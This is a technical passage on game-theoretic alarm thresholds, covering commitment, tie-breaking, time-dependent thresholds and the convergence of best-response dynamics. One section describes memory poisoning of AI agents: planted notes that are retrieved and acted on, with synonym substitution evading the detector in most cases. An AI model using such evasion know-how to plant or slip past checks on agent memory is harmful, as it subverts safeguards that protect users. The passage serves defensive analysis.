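The defender can find the best mix by solving one linear program for each possible attack. Each program finds the mix with the lowest expected loss among those to which that attack is a best response, and the defender then picks the result with the lowest loss. Lisý and colleagues use this method, which comes from Conitzer and Sandholm. It takes at most ten seconds for 100 thresholds.

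Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities of thresholds 1 and 2 in the three-level game. The three linear programs are:

| Intended attack | Conditions for it to be a best response | Defender's cost | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity 1 | $x_1\ge 1/4$ and $x_1+x_2\ge 2/5$ | $4+7x_1+2x_2$ | 6.05 |
| Intensity 2 | $x_1\le 1/4$ and $x_1+5x_2\ge 1$ | $8-x_1+2x_2$ | 8.05 |
| Intensity 3 | $x_1+x_2\le 2/5$ and $x_1+5x_2\le 1$ | $12-5x_1-10x_2$ | 9.25 |

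The defender should aim for an attack of intensity 1 by choosing thresholds 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/20 and 3/5. The cost is then 6.05.

This is the same mix as at the Nash equilibrium, where the defender loses 7.83. The losses differ only because the attacker chooses intensities differently. It earns 1 from every intensity against this mix, so it is indifferent between them. At the Nash equilibrium, the attacker has to use all three intensities. If it always chose intensity 1, the defender would switch to threshold 3 and lose only 4, and the attacker would then switch to intensity 3. A committed defender cannot switch, so the attacker can always choose intensity 1 without starting that cycle.

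Commitment therefore has value only if the attacker believes it. An operator who publishes the mix and then secretly uses threshold 3 every day saves 2.05 a day at first, but loses 12 a day once attackers notice.

Lisý and colleagues overlook this temptation in their written definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium. They require that the defender can't gain by changing strategy while the attack stays the same, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. The announced mix in the three-level game doesn't meet this condition, since 4 is less than 6.05. Their algorithm doesn't impose it, so the error doesn't affect their results.

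### Ties

The figure of 6.05 holds only if an indifferent attacker picks the attack the defender prefers. Game theorists call a solution with this tie-breaking rule a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. An attacker who broke ties the other way would choose intensity 3, and the defender's loss from the same mix would be 9.25.

This assumption gives the defender little, because the defender can usually break the tie itself. With probabilities of 0.26, 0.15 and 0.59, an attack of intensity 1 still earns the attacker 1, while intensities 2 and 3 earn 0.96 and 0.95. The attacker then strictly prefers intensity 1, and the defender loses 6.12. A smaller change to the probabilities brings the loss closer to 6.05.

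But if ties go against the defender, the cost approaches 6.05 as the probabilities approach the tie, then jumps to 9.25 at the tie itself. No mix is then best, because a slightly better one always exists. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* studies where to place sensors against an attacker who chooses a route through a network. It gives an even smaller example, with one route that the defender monitors with probability $p$. An attack gives the attacker $1-2p$ and the defender $4p-1$, because the defender gains a lot from catching an intruder. If the attacker stays away, both get nothing. As $p$ rises towards 1/2, the defender's payoff approaches 1. At exactly 1/2 the attacker is indifferent, and if it stays away the defender gets 0. Breaking ties in the defender's favour restores an optimum, which is the main technical reason for the convention.

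Lisý and colleagues say that the convention is generally not restrictive, because a minimal change to the mix can make the preferred attack the only best response. But if two attacks earn the attacker the same amount against every threshold and do different amounts of damage, no change to the mix can make the attacker prefer the less harmful one, so the defender should plan for the more harmful one.

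A small margin also protects against errors in the defender's estimates. With probabilities of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.54, intensity 1 remains the attacker's best choice even if an undetected attack of intensity 3 is worth 3.5 rather than 3. The defender loses 6.22 with these probabilities, which is 0.17 more than without the margin.

### When commitment gains nothing

If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, as is usually assumed, announcing the best mix leaves the defender no worse off than any Nash equilibrium would. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves this by supposing that the defender announces its mix from some Nash equilibrium. Every attack that the attacker uses at that equilibrium is a best response to the mix. Because the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, it picks the least harmful best response, which does no more damage than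 the average of the attacks used at equilibrium. The best announced mix is at least as good for the defender as this one.

In the zero-sum-equivalent version of the three-level game, with damages of 6, 8 and 10, the defender loses 8.05 whether or not it announces its mix of thresholds. Any attack that is best for the attacker is also the worst for the defender, so it doesn't matter how the attacker breaks ties, and the defender can't steer the attacker towards a milder attack. Randomising still helps, because the defender would lose 10 with the best fixed threshold.

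Announcing a mix of thresholds can lower the defender's cost even in a game that shares its best responses with a zero-sum game. Suppose the damages are 4, 8 and 10. No threshold catches intensity 1, so lowering its damage from 6 to 4 doesn't change the defender's best response to any mix of attacks, and the Nash equilibrium stays the same. The defender's cost is 7.70 at that equilibrium but 6.05 with the best announced mix. The lower damage matters under commitment because the defender can now lead the attacker to intensity 1.

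The same applies to the model of Dritsoula and colleagues if the damage differs from the attacker's reward by an amount that depends only on the attack. A defender who announces a strategy should take this difference into account. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* shows that the gain from commitment in such cases is at most the difference between the largest and smallest of these amounts. In the example, this bound is 2 and the actual gain is 1.65.

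Commitment also changes the effect of harsher penalties. In the original three-level game, raising the attacker's penalty from 2 to 4 leaves the defender's cost at the Nash equilibrium unchanged at 7.83. If the defender announces its mix, the same change lowers its cost from 6.05 to 5.40. With the higher penalty, the defender needs fewer strict days to deter the stronger attacks, and this reduces its cost because the attacker stays at intensity 1.

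### When a fixed threshold can be announced

An announced fixed threshold and the attack that follows can also form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker is already best-responding, so the only remaining condition, given in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, is that the announced choice is also the defender's best response to that attack. Threshold 2 in the three-level game fails this condition. The condition also failed in all three small networks the paper checked, where the defender could have gained 8, 5 and 8 by moving its sensors after the attacker had committed to a route.

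Even when this condition fails, announcing a fixed threshold can be far better for the defender than the Nash equilibrium. In case A of the Gaussian-score game, the defender's cost at the equilibrium threshold of 2 is 0.943. If the defender instead announces a threshold of 1.45, the best available attack is worth about −0.007, so the attacker doesn't attack. The false-alarm rate rises from 2.3% to 7.4%, but with no attacks the defender's cost falls to 0.33. In case B, announcing a threshold of 1.54 reduces the cost from 0.961 to 0.13.

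Neither outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because once the attacker stays away, the defender would like to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms. An operator who judges a detector by the attacks it catches is especially likely to raise it, since a detector that deters every attack produces only false alarms.

The benefit also depends on knowing the attacker's penalty. In case A the penalty is 2.477. If the true value is below about 2.44, a threshold of 1.45 does not deter the attacker. About 81% of attacks then get through, and the defender's loss is 1.14, worse than at the equilibrium. A threshold of 1.3 gives a loss of 0.43 and deters the attacker as long as the penalty is at least about 1.9, so it seems the better choice for a defender who is unsure of the penalty.

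An attacker in the three-level game can always attack at intensity 1 without risk, so the defender can't deter every attack. But in the Gaussian-score game, noise means that any attack risks detection, and a fixed threshold can make that risk too high for an attack to be worthwhile.

### Savings on real ROC curves

Lisý and colleagues tested announced mixes on ROC curves from a real network intrusion detection system. They assumed that adaptive and non-adaptive attackers were equally common, and set the defender's loss from a false alarm at 15 and the attacker's penalty for being detected at 2. The reward for an undetected attack rose in proportion to its intensity, up to 10. They gave each side 11 thresholds for two detectors, one for password guessing and one for Skype supernodes (computers that relay traffic for other Skype users). Ten thresholds were evenly spaced in false-alarm rate,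 and the eleventh was the best fixed threshold against an adaptive attacker.

For both detectors, the best announced mix reduced the defender's cost by more than 10% compared with the best fixed threshold. The attacker responded with the weakest attack that the mix made worthwhile, at the lowest threshold in use. In the solution that Lisý and colleagues describe, the defender used the high threshold with the lowest background cost 54% of the time. It used a strict threshold, with a false-alarm rate just below 80%, 13.5% of the time. These occasional strict settings made the attacker cut its intensity to less than half of what it would have chosen against the best fixed threshold. At the Nash equilibrium, the attacker spread its attacks almost evenly over all the thresholds the defender used, which is the main reason the defender's cost was higher there.

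They repeated the calculation for 34 further ROC curves from the same system:

| | Smallest saving | Largest saving | Mean saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced mix | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5% | 14% | 9% |

The savings are relative to the best fixed threshold, which already allows for the attacker's reaction. Randomising therefore accounts for about nine percentage points of the average saving, and commitment for another six.

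In a further experiment, they used a port-scan detector with only two thresholds and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 20. As in the three-level game, higher penalties reduced the defender's loss under the best announced mix and let the defender use the lower, stricter threshold less often. At penalties of 5 or more, the defender could stop all attacks by using that threshold often enough. An attack with reward $r$ no longer benefits the attacker when the chance of detection reaches $r/(r+P)$, where $P$ is the penalty. For a reward of 10, this chance is 83% at a penalty of 2 and 33% at a penalty of 20.

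The ROC curves come from real traffic, but the attackers and their payoffs are assumptions. The strict settings would also be hard to use in practice, because they would flag about 80% of harmless cases, and few teams could suddenly inspect so many on one day in seven.

### Thresholds that vary over the day

If the damage from an attack changes over time, a defender can also improve on a fixed threshold without randomising. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection*, studied a water network in which an attacker adds a toxic chemical. Contamination does more harm when people use more water. The defender publishes a timetable of thresholds, and the attacker chooses when to start the attack and how strong to make it.

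Their detector adds up deviations from the expected water quality over time and raises an alarm when the total passes the threshold. A higher threshold therefore delays detection rather than preventing it. The attacker's payoff is the total damage done before the alarm. The defender loses the same amount, plus the cost of false alarms and of each threshold change.

With only five thresholds and 144 ten-minute steps in a day, there are more than $10^{100}$ timetables. Ghafouri and colleagues avoid checking them all by first fixing a bound $M$ on the damage that any attack may do, and then finding the cheapest timetable that respects it. For one type of attack and no fee for changes, let $C_n(m)$ be the lowest possible cost of false alarms from step $n$ onwards, if an undetected attack may already have been running for $m$ steps. If such an attack would already have done more than $M$ in damage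 by step $n$, then $C_n(m)$ is infinite. Otherwise

$$C_n(m)=\min_{s}\Bigl[c_F\,F(s)+C_{n+1}\bigl(\min\{\delta(s),\,m+1\}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $F(s)$ is the false-alarm probability at threshold $s$ and $\delta(s)$ is the detection delay. The minimum inside the brackets updates the age of the oldest attack that could still be undetected. Attacks older than $\delta(s)$ set off an alarm, and the others grow one step older. The program starts at the last step and works backwards, which is the method known as dynamic programming.

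It then repeats the calculation for every possible value of $M$, adds $M$ to the cost of each timetable, and picks the timetable with the smallest total. There are few possible values, because each is the damage from one type of attack over one unbroken stretch of time. The program also keeps track of the previous threshold to include the fee for changes. The running time grows polynomially with the number of steps but exponentially with the number of attack types.

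In the case study, Ghafouri and colleagues used six weeks of measurements from an American water utility and simulated attacks of six strengths. A false alarm cost 10 and a change of threshold cost 1. The results were:

| | Best fixed threshold | Best timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.4 to 16.4 |
| Damage from the best-response attack | 144.00 | 120.00 |
| False alarms and changes | 78.45 | 67.72 |
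| Defender's total loss | 222.45 | 187.72 |

The timetable reduces the loss by about 16%. It lowers the threshold when demand is high and raises it when demand is low, so both the damage and the other costs fall. The advantage shrinks as the cost of changing the threshold rises, and at a cost of 13.5 or more the best timetable is a fixed threshold.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated 42 days, and the average loss under the timetable was 195.83, about 4% above the calculated value. The 42 days match the length of their six-week dataset, so they seem to include the two thirds of the data used to train the detector, which makes the test weaker than it appears.

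*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) used a simpler version that divided the day into hours, and reported a larger reduction in the total, from 181.86 to 138.88. Unlike the earlier reduction, this one came from lower damage, which fell from 99 to 39, while the combined cost of false alarms and threshold changes rose from about 83 to about 100.

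The attacker in these models knows the whole timetable, so the savings don't depend on secrecy. They also don't depend on how the attacker breaks ties, because all of its best responses do the same damage. For the same reason, a defender who randomised over timetables would gain nothing from announcing the probabilities, though randomising might still be better than any single timetable. The 2016 paper lists random thresholds as future work.

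The 2019 paper also considers accidents such as burst pipes, which happen at random times. Timetables designed only for attacks did almost as well when half of the damage term came from accidents. Timetables designed for the combination did much worse against attacks alone. An attacker looks for a moment when demand is high and detection is slow, which an accident hits only by chance.

### Accepting reports from untrusted computers

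An announced threshold can also determine what a system accepts. In the *game of coding*, a data collector pays several computers to perform the same calculation, and an adversary may control most of them. The collector announces the largest difference it will allow between the reports. If the reports are within that limit, it accepts them and uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest. The adversary wants the result to be wrong, but it earns a reward and influences the result only if the collector accepts the reports.

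Suppose a collector receives reports from two computers, one honest with an error of at most $\Delta$ and the other controlled by an adversary. If the collector accepts reports up to $3\Delta$ apart, an adversary who reports the true value plus $2\Delta$ is always accepted, and the midpoint is wrong by at most $1.5\Delta$. With a limit of $2\Delta$, the adversary can safely add only $\Delta$. A stricter limit forces the adversary to choose between a smaller error and a risk of rejection, but if it is too strict, the collector also rejects useful results. An alarm threshold involves the same trade-off, and the attacker again moderates the attack to stay within the limit.

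Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) prove in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* that the adversary gains nothing by adapting its errors to the true value, which it knows and the collector doesn't. The true value cancels out when the collector compares reports, so both the chance of acceptance and the size of the error depend only on the errors in the reports. The adversary can get the same result by drawing its errors from one average distribution. The collector's best threshold is therefore the same whether or not the adversary adapts. They report that earlier work in the series showed how a collector that doesn't know the adversary's payoffs can learn a good threshold from repeated rounds.

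### Poisoned memories and the hard cutoff

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) applies the commitment model to AI agents that store notes from earlier conversations. An attacker plants a note that the agent will later retrieve and act on. The note has to resemble users' questions to be retrieved, so the detector scores this resemblance and rejects any new note that scores above a threshold, which the attacker knows. In Gowda's tests, an attacker who replaced about four or five words per note with synonyms evaded the detector in 80% to 100% of cases, and the agent retrieved the notes as often as before.

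Gowda also offers a proof that a best threshold exists, which relies on the attacker's best responses being *upper hemicontinuous*. This means that if a series of thresholds approaches some value, and the best attacks against them approach some attack, then that attack is also a best response at the value itself. A hard cutoff can violate this condition when the possible attacks are separate items, as texts are. In the login case, if an attacker can make only whole numbers of guesses per second, one guess is the best response to thresholds of 1.9, 1.99 and 1.999, but at exactly 2, only two guesses is a best response.

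The proof has a second gap. It shows that the attacker's success is upper semicontinuous in the threshold, which guarantees a maximum, but the defender needs a minimum. The proof also omits the cost of false alarms, which Gowda's definition of the game includes. Without that cost, the conclusion holds trivially, because the defender picks the strictest threshold allowed.

When false alarms are counted, there may be no best threshold. Suppose each guess that gets through does damage of 1 per second, and false alarms add a loss of $(3-s)/2$ at a threshold $s$ between 1 and 3. The total loss is 2 at threshold 1 and falls towards 1.5 as the threshold approaches 2. At 2 it jumps to 2.5, because a second guess now gets through, and it stays at 2 or above for higher thresholds. The defender can therefore always do better by moving closer to 2 without reaching it. A best threshold does exist if notes,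 including harmless ones, can have only finitely many scores, because the total loss then changes only at those scores.

Another remedy is to raise the alarm at the threshold as well as above it. A threshold of 2 then stops the second guess and gives the defender a loss of 1.5, the lowest achievable. But if attacks can take any intensity, this rule leaves the attacker with no best response, because it can always do better by moving a little closer to the threshold. In that case the usual rule, which lets through an attack exactly at the threshold, works better. Ghafouri and colleagues address the same difficulty by assuming that the detection delay doesn't jump just below any threshold. They explain that without this assumption the defender's loss might have no minimum, but that the problem has almost no practical relevance, since computers store thresholds with limited precision.

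## Whether best-response sweeps settle

To announce a good threshold, a defender has to predict the attacker's reply. The defender can instead set the threshold that works best against recent attacks and update it the same way when the attacks change. The attacker can adjust just as simply, by finding the strongest attack that still gets through. If this process settled, both sides would reach an equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs.

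### Where a sweep can stop

In an *alternating* sweep, the players take turns switching to a best response to the other's current strategy. In a *simultaneous* sweep, both switch at once, each to a best response to the other's previous strategy. A player who already has a best response does not switch. A *better* response is any strategy that earns more than the current one, even if another would earn still more. For example, an operator who lowers the threshold slightly and keeps the change if losses fall is making better responses.

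A sweep can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, because it stops when neither player can gain by changing strategy, and each move is a single strategy rather than a random mix. On a continuous scale, a sweep can also approach a pair of strategies without ever reaching it. If payoffs are continuous, this limit is an equilibrium too. If a player had a better strategy at the limit, that strategy would also have been better than the player's moves close to the limit, so the player wouldn't have made them.

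If detection is certain and thresholds are continuous, the defender may have no best response, because it wants the highest threshold below the current attack and no such number exists. Sweeps in that game therefore need a grid.

On a grid, if best responses are unique, an alternating sweep either settles at a pure equilibrium or cycles forever. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, draw an arrow from each strategy to the opponent's best response to it. Because exactly one arrow leaves each strategy and there are finitely many strategies, a path along the arrows must eventually return to a strategy it has already visited and repeat from there. If the loop contains just two strategies, they are best responses to each other and form a pure equilibrium, while a longer loop keeps the sweep cycling.

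Two different loops can't share a strategy, because only one arrow leaves each strategy. A game can therefore have both a pure equilibrium and a longer cycle, and which one the sweep reaches depends on where it starts. A later section covers how common such cycles are.

### The cycle in the three-level game

The three-level game has no pure equilibrium, so its sweeps must cycle. Starting from threshold 3 and intensity 3, an alternating sweep goes through six states:

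| Threshold, intensity | Defender's cost | Attacker's payoff | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | The defender lowers the threshold to 2, which catches the attack and costs only 2 in false alarms. |
| 2, 3 | 2 | −2 | The attacker drops to intensity 2, the strongest attack that threshold 2 misses. |
| 2, 2 | 10 | 2 | The defender lowers the threshold to 1. False alarms cost 5 more, but the attack no longer does damage of 8. |
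| 1, 2 | 7 | −2 | The attacker drops to intensity 1, which no threshold catches. |
| 1, 1 | 11 | 1 | The defender can't stop this attack, so it raises the threshold to 3 and saves 7 in false alarms. |
| 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | The attacker returns to intensity 3, which now goes undetected. |

All three thresholds and all three intensities lie on this loop, so every alternating sweep joins it. A simultaneous sweep from the same start goes through the same six states, because in each one player is already playing a best response. But a simultaneous sweep from threshold 1 and intensity 3 moves to threshold 2 and intensity 1, then to threshold 3 and intensity 2, and then back to where it started.

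If the players spend equally long in each of the six states, the defender's average cost is 46/6, or 7.67. This is slightly below the 7.83 at the Nash equilibrium, but the defender can't count on it, because the average depends on how quickly each player reacts. If the attacker reacts within minutes and the defender updates once a month, the defender spends almost all its time at costs of 12, 10 and 11, which average 11. If these speeds are reversed, the average is 4.33.

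The attacker may also stop behaving as the sweep requires, because the six states earn it only 0.5 on average, while intensity 1 always earns 1. It can do better still if it notices that the defender always replies to the previous day's attack, since it can then predict each new threshold and match it on the same day. The attacker then earns 2 on average and the defender loses 11, more than it would lose with the best fixed threshold. The defender can guarantee an average loss of at most 7.83 with the random mix described earlier.

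Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, criticise best-response dynamics because each player expects the opponent to repeat its last move, and can repeat the same predictable error every time without noticing the cycle.

A finer grid makes the cycle longer. In the earlier example, the background cost is $1-s$ up to a threshold of 1/2 and $s$ above it, and attacks that get through add 0.2. With thresholds 0.03 apart, the defender starts at 0.50, where false alarms and background attacks cost least, and the attacker matches it. The defender undercuts the attack by one step, the attacker follows, and this continues down to 0.32. Another step down would cost the defender 0.71, while going back to 0.50 and accepting the attack costs 0.70, so the defender goes back and the undercutting starts again. Economists call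 this pattern an Edgeworth cycle when it occurs in price wars. The defender's average cost over the cycle's 14 states is 0.704, slightly more than the 0.70 cost of leaving the threshold at 0.50.

### Potential games

Bervoets and Faure note that there is no general theorem for determining whether a best-response process converges. Game theorists have instead found special classes of games in which it does.

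Finite potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996, are the best-known games in which best-response sweeps always settle. In a potential game, one function of both players' strategies rises whenever either player makes a profitable change. Because the game is finite, the function can't keep rising forever, so every sequence of profitable changes ends, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium. The players don't need to choose best responses, since any profitable change raises the function.

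An improvement cycle rules such a function out, because the function would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value. The three-level game has an improvement cycle with only four steps:

1. At threshold 3, the attacker moves from intensity 2 to 3 and gains 1.
2. The defender lowers the threshold from 3 to 2 and gains 10.
3. The attacker moves from intensity 3 to 2 and gains 4.
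4. The defender raises the threshold from 2 to 3 and gains 2.

The last step is a better response but not the best one, because threshold 1 would have reduced the defender's loss by 3 rather than 2. An operator who makes only small corrections that clearly reduce the loss could therefore also keep returning to the same thresholds.

The strictest kind of potential game requires the function to change by exactly as much as the payoff of the player who moves. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) tests this by checking whether the players' gains add up to zero around every closed path of four different states, but in the cycle above they add up to 17.

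No threshold game with certain detection passes the test if one threshold misses two different attacks and a lower one catches only the stronger of them. Let $t$ be the intensity of the stronger attack. Around the four states, the false-alarm costs cancel, and so does everything that concerns the weaker attack. The gains add up to

$$\bigl(r(t)+P\bigr)+d(t),$$

where $r(t)+P$ is what the attacker loses through detection and $d(t)$ is the damage the defender avoids. In the three-level game these are 5 and 12. The sum would be zero only if detection helped one side as much as it helped the other, and here it helps one and hurts the other.

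The looser kind of potential can still exist. If false alarms matter so much to the defender that it ranks the thresholds in the same order whatever the attack, it never has a reason to return to a threshold it has left, so there is no improvement cycle. But the defender's best threshold in such a game doesn't depend on what the attacker does.

*Weakly acyclic* games fall between potential games and games that always cycle. From any starting point in such a game, some sequence of better or best responses leads to a pure equilibrium, although other sequences may cycle. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* shows that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a scheduler, a rule that guarantees convergence by forbidding some of the moves. A defender can't impose such a rule on an attacker, so the result is more useful to someone who simulates both sides.

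### Strategic complements

Strategies are *strategic complements* if one player raising their strategy makes it more profitable for the other to raise theirs. Price competition between shops with slightly different products is a typical case, because a shop can charge more when its rival does. Donald Topkis showed in 1979 that best responses in such games never fall as the opponent's strategy rises, and that these games have a lowest and a highest pure equilibrium.

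Milgrom and Roberts extended this to how people learn to play. If both players start at their lowest strategies and best-respond, their strategies can only rise, and they approach the lowest equilibrium. If they start at their highest strategies, they come down to the highest equilibrium. Any other sweep stays between these two sweeps. Under best-response sweeps, learning from the opponent's average past behaviour, Bayesian learning and many other rules, play eventually lies between the two extreme equilibria (their Theorem 8). If there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it from any starting point.

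If a game has several equilibria, the theorem doesn't guarantee that play settles. Suppose two people each want to use the same channel as the other. If they start on different channels and always switch at the same time, they never end up on the same one. In an alternating sweep, only one person switches at a time, so the first move puts them on the same channel.

When two players each choose a single number, their best responses need only both rise or both fall as the opponent's number rises. If both fall, reversing one player's scale makes both rise. Milgrom and Roberts credit this device to Xavier Vives, who used it for two firms choosing how much to produce. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* proves a related result for a wider class of games. Best responses in this class may rise or fall as long as their slopes are reciprocal, and every best-response path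 in a finite game of the class reaches an equilibrium in finitely many steps.

Threshold games usually lack this reciprocity. The attacker's best response rises with the threshold, because a higher threshold lets through a stronger attack. The defender's best responses to intensities 1, 2 and 3 in the three-level game are thresholds 3, 1 and 2, which neither rise nor fall steadily. In the Gaussian-score game, the defender's best response is $\tau=a/2+(\ln K)/a$. If false alarms outweigh missed attacks, so that $K$ is above 1, this threshold falls as the attack gets stronger, until the intensity reaches $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. A very weak attack looks so much like harmless use that catching it isn't worth the false alarms, so the defender starts with a high threshold and lowers it as the attack becomes easier to distinguish. Reversing the order of one scale doesn't help, because it reverses both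 slopes and their signs still differ.

Dindoš and Mezzetti (2006), in *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games*, show that opposite slopes can prevent convergence even when players experiment at random instead of playing best responses. In their process, a randomly chosen player tries a random new strategy and keeps it only if it earns more. They prove that this almost always leads to an equilibrium if the slopes have the same sign at every equilibrium that is stable under a related, gradual adjustment. They also construct a two-player game in which the process doesn't converge, where the only equilibrium has slopes of opposite sign. If players choose from a grid, the process does reach the equilibrium, but the average time it takes grows without limit as the grid gets finer. A simulation on a coarse grid can therefore settle even when players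 in practice would take far too long to do so.

Both slopes can be positive if missed attacks outweigh false alarms. In a sweep of the Gaussian-score game with $K=0.8$ and no penalty for a detected attack, the intensity falls from 1 to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.79, and the threshold settles at about 0.11. But this threshold raises an alarm on about 46% of harmless cases, so probably few operators are in this position.

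### Contraction, and the Gaussian-score game

A sweep can settle even when the slopes have opposite signs, if the reactions are weak enough. Suppose the threshold is off its equilibrium value by a small amount $e$. The attacker's best response is then off by about $\alpha e$, where $\alpha$ is the slope of the attacker's reaction, and the defender's reply is off by about $\delta\alpha e$, where $\delta$ is the slope of the defender's. Each round therefore multiplies the error by about $\delta\alpha$. If this product is between −1 and 1, the error shrinks and a sweep that starts close enough to the equilibrium settles there. If the product stays within some narrower range, such as −0.9 to 0.9, for all strategies, the sweep is a *contraction*, so there is only one equilibrium and the sweep settles there from any starting point.

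The same condition applies to simultaneous sweeps, where the error is multiplied by $\delta\alpha$ every two steps.

In the Gaussian-score game, differentiating the two best-response conditions gives

$$\delta=\frac12-\frac{\ln K}{a^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1+zM}{2+zM},$$

where $z=\tau-a$ and $M=\Phi(z)/\varphi(z)$. In cases A and B, $z$ is 1 and $M$ is 3.477, so $\alpha$ is 0.82 in both. The defender's slopes differ:

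| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium intensity and threshold | 1 and 2 | 0.6 and 1.6 |
| Attacker's slope, $\alpha$ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Defender's slope, $\delta$ | −1.00 | −1.67 |
| Product | −0.82 | −1.36 |

In both cases the error changes sign each round, but it shrinks by 18% per round in case A and grows by 36% per round in case B. The defender overreacts in case B because the attack is weaker, and a small change in a weak attack makes a large difference to how many false alarms are worth accepting.

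Case A settles from any starting threshold, although it isn't a contraction, because the defender's reaction gets very steep for weak attacks. The defender's best response to an attack is never below $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, or 1.73, and the attacker stays away only if the threshold is below about 1.46, so the defender's response never stops the attacks. Starting from 1.73, the threshold goes to 2.31, 1.82, 2.18, 1.88, 2.11 and 1.92, and converges to 2.

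In case B, the attacker stays away once the threshold falls below about 1.54, which is only 0.06 under the equilibrium. A sweep that starts at a threshold of 1.610 moves to 1.587, 1.619, 1.575, 1.635, 1.555, 1.666 and 1.519. The last value is below the cutoff, so the attacker stays away. The defender then sees only false alarms and raises the threshold as far as it can. If the maximum is 3, the attacker returns with an intensity of 1.78, and the defender lowers the threshold to 1.33. The attacker stays away again, the defender raises the threshold back to 3, and the sweep repeats these four states from then on.

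Case B shows that players who best-respond need not converge to a pure equilibrium, even when it is the only one. *The relationship between stability and uniqueness* makes the same point in general and cites an example Herbert Scarf published in 1960.

### When an equilibrium exists but training misses it

Suppose that detection is certain and that a stronger attack never does less damage than a weaker one. Then, ties aside, best-response sweeps settle exactly when a pure equilibrium exists. If threshold $s^*$ is part of a pure equilibrium, the earlier conditions imply that $s^*$ has the lowest background cost and that every lower threshold costs more by at least the damage of an attack at $s^*$. Against an attack above $s^*$, the defender can do no better than $s^*$, which catches it at the lowest possible cost. Against an attack at or below $s^*$, lowering the threshold enough to catch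 it costs at least as much as the damage it prevents. So $s^*$ is a best response to every attack, and unless there are ties, the defender moves there at once and stays.

Classifiers with many features behave differently. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies adversarial training, a standard way to make a classifier resistant to manipulated inputs. The procedure is an alternating sweep in a zero-sum game: the developer alters the training data to fool the current classifier as much as possible, retrains the classifier on the altered data, and repeats.

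In Balcan and colleagues' model, the classifier adds up weighted features, and the attacker can shift each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose one feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and $\varepsilon$ is 2. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the averages to −1 and +1, so retraining makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the original averages the other way, to +3 and −3, and retraining makes the weight positive again. They prove that a weight on any feature whose average is at most $\varepsilon$ can't keep its sign from one round to the next. If there are enough such features, and the penalty on large weights is heavy enough, the classifier keeps relying on them and the training never converges.

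The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, in which the classifier is always the same and ignores these features. In the example, the attacker shifts the averages by exactly 1, so that both are zero and the feature doesn't help predict the class. The classifier's best response is to give the feature a weight of zero, which makes every shift equally good for the attacker and leaves it no reason to choose this one. If it leaves the feature alone, as it does under the convention that Balcan and colleagues use, the next classifier gives the feature a positive weight, and the alternation starts. Mixed equilibria have the same weakness, because an indifferent player has to make exactly the choice that gives the opponent no reason to change strategy.

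Balcan and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the sweep. Because the classifier is linear, a formula gives the attacker's best reply to any set of weights. The developer can insert this formula into the classifier's loss and minimise the result once. In the threshold setting, this corresponds to computing the commitment solution instead of alternating best responses. The resulting classifier ignores the vulnerable features. In their experiments, standard adversarial training didn't converge and the equilibrium classifier was robust, both consistent with the theory.

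Some training games have no stable point for best-response sweeps to reach. Generative adversarial networks train a generator to produce data that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) gives an example in which the discriminator can always give the generator's current output a score of at most 0.001 while giving real data an average score of at least 1/3. The generator can then always switch to an output that scores 1. The scores keep jumping and the sweep can't converge, for much the same reason as in the three-level game.

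### Damped updates

A simple remedy for overreaction is to move only part of the way to the best response. Let $b(\tau)$ be the defender's best reply to the attack that follows threshold $\tau$. A damped defender sets

$$\tau_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,\tau+\lambda\,b(\tau),$$

where $\lambda$ is a step size between 0 and 1. Each round now multiplies a small error by $1-\lambda+\lambda\delta\alpha$. In case B, where $\delta\alpha$ is −1.36, the error shrinks if $\lambda$ is below about 0.85. With half steps, the multiplier is −0.18, so the error all but disappears within two or three rounds.

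Sweeps with half steps also settle when the attacker stays away at first. If the threshold starts at 1.50, the attacker doesn't attack, so the defender raises it to 2.25, halfway to the maximum of 3. The attacker then attacks, and the threshold falls to 1.75 and then to 1.60, where it settles.

The defender doesn't need the attacker to cooperate for this. Corchón and Mas-Colell (1996), in *On the stability of best reply and gradient systems*, prove a more general result for when both sides move gradually. If there are two players and each player's strategy is a single number, a class of gradual adjustment procedures, including best replies, converges. The result doesn't strictly cover an attacker who can stay away, because staying away isn't a point on the attacker's intensity scale.

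Settling isn't always good for the defender. At the equilibrium of case B, the defender's cost is 0.961. In the loop between thresholds 3 and 1.33, its average cost is about 0.40 if the four states last equally long, because the attacker is absent half the time. A defender who announces a threshold of 1.54 and keeps it has a cost of 0.13. Damping leads to the equilibrium, which is the worst of these three outcomes. It is useful for finding the equilibrium, but an operator who wants to lose less would do better to consider how the attacker will respond to a threshold than to respond to the last attack.

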